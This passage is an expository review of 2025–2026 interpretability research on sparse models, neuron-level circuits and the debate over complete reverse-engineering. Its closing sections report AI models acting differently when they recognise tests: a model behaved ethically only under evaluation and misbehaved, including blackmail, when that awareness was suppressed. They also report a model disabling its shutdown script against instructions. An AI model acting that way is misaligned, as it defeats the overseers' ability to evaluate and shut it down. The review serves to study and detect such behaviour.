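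The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the last token, "E", follows "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still gives a sensible answer because other contributions outweigh this one. An analyst who read only the largest weights would find a connection that doesn't help the model predict the next token.

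To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured two properties:

- Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse.
- Helpfulness is how much the model's prediction error rises when they remove the weight. A negative value means that the model does better without it.

The size of a weight was a poor guide to how effective it was or whether it was helpful or harmful. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Among the weights from "IN", the one to "E" was the second most effective, after the one to "T", which follows "IN" even more often. The most effective weights in the model were overwhelmingly helpful, but those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

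Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the prediction error by only 0.01, compared with a training error of about 3.33. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.43% of the weights, but that is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

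The researchers doubt that a better filter would help much, and suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong basis. So Tony Wang and colleagues' worry about heads and layers applies to features too. Filtering makes individual features easier to explain by removing misleading connections, but the computation remains spread over millions of weights. Some researchers have instead returned to individual neurons, and Google DeepMind has made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

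### Models trained to have few connections

All of these methods try to untangle a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models that are less tangled from the start. Nearly every weight in an ordinary transformer is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. The researchers forced most weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and the model has less opportunity to spread a concept over many connections.

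The researchers trained the models in the usual way, but after each update they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually during training, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations. The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens.

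To find a circuit, researchers train switches that turn individual parts of the model on or off. These parts are much smaller than heads or layers, such as single neurons and single channels within a head. A part that is off is fixed at its average activation. The training balances accuracy on the task against the number of parts left on. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

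One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One signal registers that a quotation mark is there, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

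Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

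This result improves on the California Attack in one respect, because the researchers derived the error from the mechanism instead of searching for words that an attention head attends to. The model still uses a rule of thumb that fails, but an analyst can see the rule and work out when it will fail. However, the simplified account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and the researchers hand-picked the circuits they explained because they seemed simple. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other things.

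The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match frontier models, and had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The approach therefore eases the first two obstacles only in models that are impractical as chat assistants.

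### Linking sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues tried to get around the inefficiency of sparse models by training one alongside an existing ordinary model. Learned maps, which they call bridges, translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP layer. The training loss penalises inaccurate translation. It also penalises differences between the ordinary model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which switch from one model to the other partway through.

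In a test on a four-layer model, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both signals were hand-picked and the model was very small, so the tests show that the translation can work but not that the two models compute their answers in the same way. The researchers suggest linking a sparse model to a large one only on a narrow range of important prompts, such as those that involve deception or refusal.

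Another option is to make an existing model sparser through further training. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does this for attention, with a penalty on the number of positions that heads attend to. In its example of two-digit addition, a model trained with the penalty solves the problem with a much smaller circuit. This approach is closer to how developers build chat models, but it simplifies only the attention patterns. It also changes the model, so an explanation of the sparser version may not apply to the original.

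### Whether the small circuits are faithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' work using models trained on simple stories. Circuits in the sparse models were usually smaller, as they had reported, but several tests suggested that the search for circuits can produce mechanisms the model does not use.

In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 parts. That the nonsense task needed a larger circuit is some reassurance, but a faithful method should not find an accurate circuit for a task the model has never learned.

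In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The two people in the search prompts were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 of the circuits were accurate enough to keep. Many of these failed completely when both people were of the same sex, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts. The search had often found the wrong rule, and changing only the random starting point could change which rule it found.

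Drori set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 parts for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The criticism therefore concerns the search more than the sparse training, and it applies less directly to the original circuits. It still means that a small, readable circuit needs the same tests as any other.

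Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by asking whether single weights in the MLP layers make sense across all text. They set each weight to zero, note which predictions change most, and have a language model write a short Python function that describes where the weight matters. To test the function, they restore the weight only at the positions the function picks out, and then only at the other positions. The description is good if restoring the weight recovers at least 75% of its effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second. The function may pick out no more than half of all positions, because otherwise one that picked out every position would pass.

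| Model | Nonzero weights with a description that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the surviving weights have no reliable description. Knowing where a weight matters is also much less informative than knowing what it does there.

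### Decomposing the weights

Instead of forcing a model to have simple weights, an analyst can try to split the weights of an ordinary model into simple pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

matrix = sum of subcomponents + a small remainder.

Each subcomponent reads from one direction in the incoming vector and writes to one direction in the outgoing one. The researchers train the subcomponents so that the model needs as few of them as possible for any given token. The model should also give nearly the same output when the researchers remove any combination of the others.

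The word "any" matters when two pieces cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, so a simple test would class both as unnecessary, although removing either one alone would change the output. The method counts both as necessary, because training repeatedly searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most. Opposing components like those in the forbidden fact circuit would therefore have to appear in the explanation.

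The method found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Making more subcomponents available did not increase the number in use, whereas larger transcoders tend to split broad features into narrower ones.

The results for attention are especially relevant to Llama-2. Most attention subcomponents spanned several heads. In the second layer, for example, one head attended mainly to the previous token, and others did so to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to a single pair of subcomponents, one for the queries and one for the keys. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. A head-by-head analysis would have found several heads doing similar things to different degrees, although they share one mechanism. This is good evidence that analysing a model in the wrong units can make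 a computation look more scattered and varied than it is.

The decomposition is still far from complete. When the model ran with only the subcomponents marked as necessary, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original had reached after 12% of its training. The decomposition also only partly passes the test of removing any combination of subcomponents. A 20-step search for a damaging combination found one that changed the predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83, but a 320-step search found one with a divergence of 40.2. The researchers' graphs show which subcomponents influenced which others, but not the full calculation, so they don't in general reveal where a rule of thumb will fail.

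In the public discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter questioned whether the method suits the mechanisms that matter most. The method finds pieces that the model needs on only some tokens, but a tendency learned in chat training, such as deception, might be active on most tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method had found the previous-token pair, which is active on almost every token, but conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits that are always active. A chat model's habit of following its system prompt could well be always active too. The largest model in the study is about a hundredth the size of Llama-2-7b-chat and had no chat training.

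## Changing the units: individual neurons

Features and weight subcomponents come from extra training, and they only approximate the model they describe. Neurons are already part of the model, so analysing them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. For several years most researchers thought single neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be worth interpreting, but in 2026 several groups returned to studying them.

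### Why researchers set neurons aside

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three observations that turned the field away from neurons:

- A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs.
- The way a model represents a concept seems to change from one layer to the next, which makes it hard to relate neurons in different layers.
- Facts seem to be spread over many neurons, so removing or editing one fact could mean changing a large number of them.

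The best-known obstacle is that a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives this explanation. If it is right, interpreting neurons one at a time will not work, and the analyst first needs a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

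### Before and after the output projection

Part of the bad reputation came from measuring the wrong numbers. In most recent models, an MLP layer computes each neuron's activation as a product:

activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*).

Here *x* is the incoming vector, and *g* and *u* are the neuron's two learned patterns. The function SiLU stays near zero for negative inputs and roughly equals its input for large positive ones, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the second factor is negative, the activation usually is too. Finally, the output projection multiplies each activation by that neuron's fixed output vector and adds up the results.

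Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B projects the activations of 14,336 neurons into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. An analyst can study the activations before the projection or the 4,096 numbers after it. If only one neuron is active, there is one non-zero number before the projection and generally 4,096 after it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier studies had compared learned features with the numbers after the projection, which made circuits of "neurons" look far larger than they needed to be.

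Their test was subject–verb agreement. The model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" and "The athletes that the managers like" with "do". They ranked the units on 300 pairs of such sentences for each of four sentence types and scored the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. To measure faithfulness, they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit. They also ablated the circuit and left the rest intact, which should make the score fall to 0. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the numbers after the projection.

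Arora and colleagues suggest that the non-linear function explains the difference. Because it acts on each neuron separately, training is more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. No comparable function acts separately on each coordinate of the layer's output.

### About 200 neurons for agreement

Circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers closed the rest of the gap by changing the ranking method from integrated gradients to RelP, the faster of the two approximations that Li and Subramani later compared. RelP estimates how steeply the answer's score changes with a neuron's activation, treating the rescaling factor, the gating part of SiLU, and the attention weights as constants on each prompt.

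RelP also halves this slope wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, to avoid counting the result twice. For the product 3 × 4, multiplying each factor by its slope gives 12, so the two add up to 24, and halving brings the total back to 12. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while the researchers' version of integrated gradients needed ten.

With RelP, about 200 neurons reached near-perfect scores on both measures. The researchers used the simplified model only to rank neurons and ran the final tests on the original model. Features from a sparse autoencoder did about equally well, so the extra training the autoencoder required had little benefit on this task.

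The figure of 200 counts the same neuron twice if it appears at two token positions. It covers only the MLP part of the mechanism, because the attention heads keep working throughout, and it leaves out the connections between neurons. A list of 200 neurons is short enough to read, but the wiring diagram is too large. When Arora and colleagues ranked the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 of them to get above 80% faithfulness.

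### Dallas and Austin in neurons

Making a verb agree with its subject is a simple task, so the researchers also studied a question that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had used learned features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers this question. The researchers wrote 50 questions of this kind and used a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers. An existing database supplied a description of each neuron. A language model had written 20 candidates per neuron, and the database kept the one that best predicted when the neuron fires. The researchers picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

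| Group | Example of a neuron in it |
|---|---|
| Capital | One for Washington, D.C. |
| State | One for statehood |
| Dallas | One for various places in Texas |
| Texas | One in layer 6 and one in layer 21 |
| Say a capital | One for "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | One for words ending in "un" |

The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model. This is encouraging but somewhat less striking than it looks, because the researchers already knew about the earlier groups when they chose the 23 neurons by hand, and the other 234 neurons remain unexplained.

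The better evidence comes from interventions. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4 and checked the model's top answer. Scaling any group except "State" changed the answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state.

They then took one neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8,079 in layer 23, and scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions. For most questions, this alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This test is gentler than multiplying by −4, and it covers more than one prompt. The result is also expected if the model first finds the state and then looks up its capital, since blocking the second step leaves "Texas" as the answer.

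Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built an automated pipeline to group and describe the neurons.

### The argument that networks are "already clean"

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in a long informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that a network's own neurons are its interpretable building blocks. Cammarata had previously helped establish the opposite view. An earlier project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

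Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. The people who first studied it could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. On this view, the original neurons were hard to interpret because the architecture trained its deep layers badly.

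Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had a neuron for each kind. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

The old evidence also included a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car concept in a combination of neurons that later neurons would read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that nobody has published a second such circuit.

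The essay proposes that neurons in language models grow offshoots during training, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well think its inputs had nothing in common.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

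The percentages also depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one thing, as Cammarata says. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. A person who looks hard enough can find a link between most pairs of inputs, so a figure of 90% means little without a fixed rule for rejecting links. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and the figure should be read as one too.

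There is also a commercial interest, since Goodfire sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks.

### Praise and criticism

The essay spread quickly, and MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata the next day. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the magazine's report. One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. In the report, Cammarata also reinterprets a famous InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars as a detector of a V shape common to both.

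Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

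Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the good news is limited and not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Cammarata thus concedes much of Hilton's point. An analyst could correctly label every neuron in a model and still not know how they combine to produce an answer.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Potts's objection was harder to sustain a few weeks later, when Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026). The paper reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

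Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts on every token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so a neuron has most of its influence when it fires strongly.

To count a neuron's functions, they next traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping cases this way is better than judging whether the inputs look alike to a person, because it depends on what the rest of the model does with the neuron.

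Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed the neuron and replaced its activation, token by token, with values predicted from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
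- **Writing inputs.** From the description, a model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Telling a passage about Colorado from random text is easy, so the 95% is weak evidence. Simulation is much more demanding because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates, as well as the topic it responds to. Writing inputs based on the description is a good test of whether it identifies what activates the neuron, but can't show that nothing else does. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

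testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the study but notes that nobody outside the large laboratories can tell whether it applies to models with unpublished architectures.

### A smaller share but a larger number

The 2.9% result came from a single model, so the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose because the larger models have many more neurons.

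| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A larger model starts with a lower error, so 2.9% of that error is a tighter limit, which may account for some of the rise. Still, the number of neurons matters more than the share to someone who has to read them. That number is also far above the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement. The two results are compatible because choosing between "do" and "does" is a tiny part of predicting a token, and the neurons that make every other word unlikely don't count towards that choice.

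The group also found that the figure for Goodfire's model depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting it raises the share kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

Neurons inside experts may also look more selective than they are, because the router sends them only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective on the tokens the router sent them, and almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model or published its planned test of the 90% figure.

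### Reading what a neuron writes

All of these descriptions start from the inputs that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, start instead from what the neuron adds to the residual stream. This is simpler in one way, because a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation.

To put that vector into words, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced. It estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer usually changes the final vector, averaged over many pieces of text. If *J* is the matrix that describes this average effect, *w* the neuron's output vector, and *u* the unembedding column for a token, then

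effect on the token's logit ≈ activation × (*u* · *Jw*).

Direct logit attribution uses only *w* and so ignores later layers. The J-lens includes those layers' average response, which may differ from their response on a particular prompt. Some pieces of text give very noisy estimates, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding them.

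Shone and Dunlap's example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It contributes "John" to the output both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, though the two prompts have little in common. The automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

With this method, and by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, they answer each of the three objections:

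- **Unrelated inputs.** A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- **Changing representations.** A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- **Scattered facts.** Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

The first answer changes the question somewhat. The original complaint was that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and the John neuron still does. The finding helps an analyst who wants to know what a component contributed to a model's answer, because that depends on the component's output, but it is less helpful for predicting when the neuron will fire.

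The third answer is that facts are distributed. Several readable paths lead to the same output, so the analyst can name the parts but still has many of them to follow. Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic neurons, where many simple rules each added some support for the right number.

Shone and Dunlap also tried neurons in practical safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model about as well as trained methods.

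### What neurons would change in the forbidden fact study

Seven of the 35 suppressors in Llama-2-7b-chat are whole MLP layers, which Tony Wang and colleagues never opened. Each contains 11,008 neurons, so there are 77,056 to consider. First-order patching extends to them easily. A layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so the analyst can swap in one neuron's activation from the competing prompt and leave the rest of the final sum alone:

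new final vector = non-competing vector + (competing activation − non-competing activation) × neuron's output vector.

Ranking the neurons this way would show whether a few of them account for most of each layer's suppression. The 2026 results make that plausible, since Llama-2 also has gated MLP layers, but none of those results involved prohibitions.

Because each neuron has a fixed output vector, different forbidden words should involve different neurons, unless the MLP layers work in some more general way, such as by weakening any confident prediction. A suppressor head can push down whichever word it attends to, so one head can suppress many forbidden words. But a neuron that pushes down "California" pushes down the same words every time it fires with that sign, so it does not help when the forbidden word is "Football". If different words do involve different neurons, an average over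 all the facts would hide most of them. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits hardly recurred from one example to the next, which suggests that this is a real risk.

The other 28 suppressors are attention heads, which relabelling neurons doesn't explain. RelP holds the attention weights constant, as attribution graphs do, so a neuron circuit traced back from the answer would not show why L18H9 attends to the forbidden word. Tony Wang and colleagues could not explain this either.

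An analyst could instead trace the attention itself. L18H9 attends strongly only after earlier layers have added to the vectors it reads, and some of what they add comes from neurons. With the rescaling factor held fixed, each neuron that fired earlier at the forbidden word makes its own contribution to the score that the head gives that position before the softmax:

contribution to the score = activation × (query · key matrix × neuron's output vector),

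leaving aside constant factors for scaling and position. The largest contributions would show which neurons mark the word for suppression, and their descriptions might show whether they respond to the prohibition or merely to the name of a state. The same calculation works for the query at the last position. It would still leave out what earlier heads contribute.

Tracing in the other direction, from attention heads to the neurons they drive, has worked in a simple case. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) combines several heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely and depend little on the exact words. Their combined output is a roughly linear summary of the surrounding text. This summary was enough to find first-layer neurons that respond to the text's general character, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The linear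 approximation doesn't fit suppressor heads that pick out a single word.

The California Attack would be a good place to start. Restoring four MLP layers undid about half of the damage in log-odds, so the analyst could compare the neurons in those layers with and without the words "from California" and read the output vectors of those that changed most. Some might lower "California" directly, and others might raise "San Francisco". Either result would explain this error better than the list of layers, but it would not identify the other prompts on which the model fails.

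## Deciding how complete an explanation has to be

Scattered work, varied components and faulty rules of thumb make a circuit hard to describe in full, but not every use of an explanation requires a full one. An engineer who wants to correct one kind of error needs to understand only a small part of the circuit, while someone who wants to promise that a chat model will never break a prohibition needs to understand almost all of it. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had moved away from complete reverse-engineering as their main goal, though some researchers still defend it.

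### Computational irreducibility

When Tony Wang and colleagues gave up on the forbidden fact circuit, they asked whether some behaviours have no simple explanation. They took the term "computational irreducibility" from Stephen Wolfram, who introduced it for cellular automata (grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule). A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict what it will do without running it. If word suppression in Llama-2 is like this, no amount of time or computing power will produce a short explanation of it. The researchers therefore advise people whose progress has stalled to be ready to change problems or methods.

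They cite the California Attack as evidence because they doubt that a 100-page explanation could always predict the model's most likely next token.

That standard is very demanding. The 7 billion parameters of Llama-2-7b-chat take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, roughly 47,000 times the 0.3 megabytes in 100 pages of 3,000 characters. The account has to cover only one behaviour, but it also has to predict which word replaces the forbidden one. The replacement depends on which word the model ranks second for each fact, and that ranking has more to do with the facts stored in the model than with how it suppresses words. A short, correct account of the suppression alone would therefore fail.

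Proving that a behaviour is irreducible is also difficult. The researchers say this is roughly equivalent to computing its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is high, because a short program may still exist and no general procedure can compute the minimum. One of the researchers hoped for automated ways to estimate a lower bound on the complexity of circuits. First-order patching is a crude attempt at this that counts components but doesn't measure how hard each one is to interpret.

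Irreducibility is different from Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the length of the shortest description. A cellular automaton can have a one-line rule and still offer no shortcut to its millionth step, so its description is short but it takes a long time to run. Llama-2-7b-chat, by contrast, produces a token after only 32 layers, but there may be no description of what it does that is much shorter than its weights. A commenter on the public write-up doubted that uncomputability is much of a worry in a model with fewer than 50 layers, but granted that circuits can get quite large. The main concern is therefore how long an explanation has to be, which is a matter of degree.

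The researchers call irreducibility a conjecture and mention some evidence against it. Even an irreducible system can have some behaviours that are easy to predict, and the researchers found no attack that worked on the largest Llama-2 model. The attack is also weak evidence for irreducibility, because a short rule can predict it.

### "Understanding" as a goal

Tony Wang and colleagues also conclude that understanding should not be the final goal of interpretability. They illustrate this with a story about a researcher at an imaginary company, OpenMind, who claims to have a full mechanistic explanation of a frontier model. A sceptic asks why a certain jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safety training) produces a harmful response. The researcher replies that the software splits the prompt into tokens, turns them into vectors, passes these through the attention heads of the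 first layer, and so on until the response comes out. The sceptic complains that this only describes how a transformer works. The researcher answers that the company can trace every intermediate computation, and asks what more anyone could want.

The trace is complete and accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone find the next jailbreak. The researchers think a sceptic should object that the explanation gives no assurance that the model is safe, rather than argue about whether it counts as understanding. They think "understanding" is too subjective to aim for, and that people who pursue it for its own sake tend to pick methods whose results look nice and cases that are easy to explain. They recommend choosing a practical goal before starting a project and updating it along the way. They admit that this is not a precise test of which research is worth doing, and that it is hard to predict what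 basic research will lead to.

The advice is good, but the story doesn't show that understanding is the wrong goal. The sceptic asked why one jailbreak works, and a good answer would be an explanation in the ordinary sense. The researcher's trace fails because it doesn't answer any particular question.

### Google DeepMind's case for partial understanding

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reached a similar position two years later. In December 2025 it announced, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team had been disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and it named several obstacles:

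- Superposition makes a model's parts hard to separate, especially when a concept is spread over several layers.
- Self-repair prevents clean conclusions from removing or replacing a part.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a significant approximation error, which shows no sign of going away.
- Models increasingly work through long conversations, sample their text at random and call tools, all of which makes the process to be explained far more complex.

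The team added that models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace frontier models.

Some of these obstacles looked less certain a year later. Cammarata disputes the evidence for superposition, and circuits made of neurons have no reconstruction error. But self-repair is still a problem, and neuron circuits that explain one-token answers do little to explain a model that spends an hour calling tools.

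The team proposes judging methods by proxy tasks instead. A proxy task is an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards a more distant goal, such as detecting deception in future models. To check whether a task is suitable, researchers should ask whether success would convince them that they had made progress towards that goal.

The team's work on sparse autoencoders shows why it wanted such tests. It spent much of 2024 on the autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew how useful a slightly better one would be. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were more useful for discovering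 things that nobody had thought to look for.

The team acknowledges that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task can end up solving only that task. For example, a lie detector that catches a model writing "I should lie now" might get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

The team considers ambitious reverse-engineering one of several approaches that might work, and wants to judge it by the same practical tests as the others.

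### Steering against evaluation awareness

The team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The 0% was therefore meaningless as a measure of how the model behaves outside tests.

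Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then partly suppressed Sonnet's evaluation awareness by subtracting a steering vector for it. Gong and colleagues had used the same kind of vector to switch tool calls on and off. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time. The team derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

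This is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence about the true rate. Because the vector only partly suppressed the awareness, the rate without any awareness could be higher than 8%. But the vector could also have caused some of the misbehaviour as a side effect, and the true rate could then be lower. Google DeepMind describes ruling out side effects as a core difficulty in this kind of work. It also reports that many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it blackmail anyone, although blackmail had increased under other steering. Estimating the true rate would therefore require knowing more about what each vector changes than Lindsey's team needed to expose the problem.

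Sometimes researchers can find the cause of a behaviour without looking inside the model. Google DeepMind's team studied a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solves a series of mathematics problems after being told that it will be shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that this behaviour seemed to come from confusion over two instructions that the model could not both follow, although it looked like a desire for self-preservation. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the model always complied.

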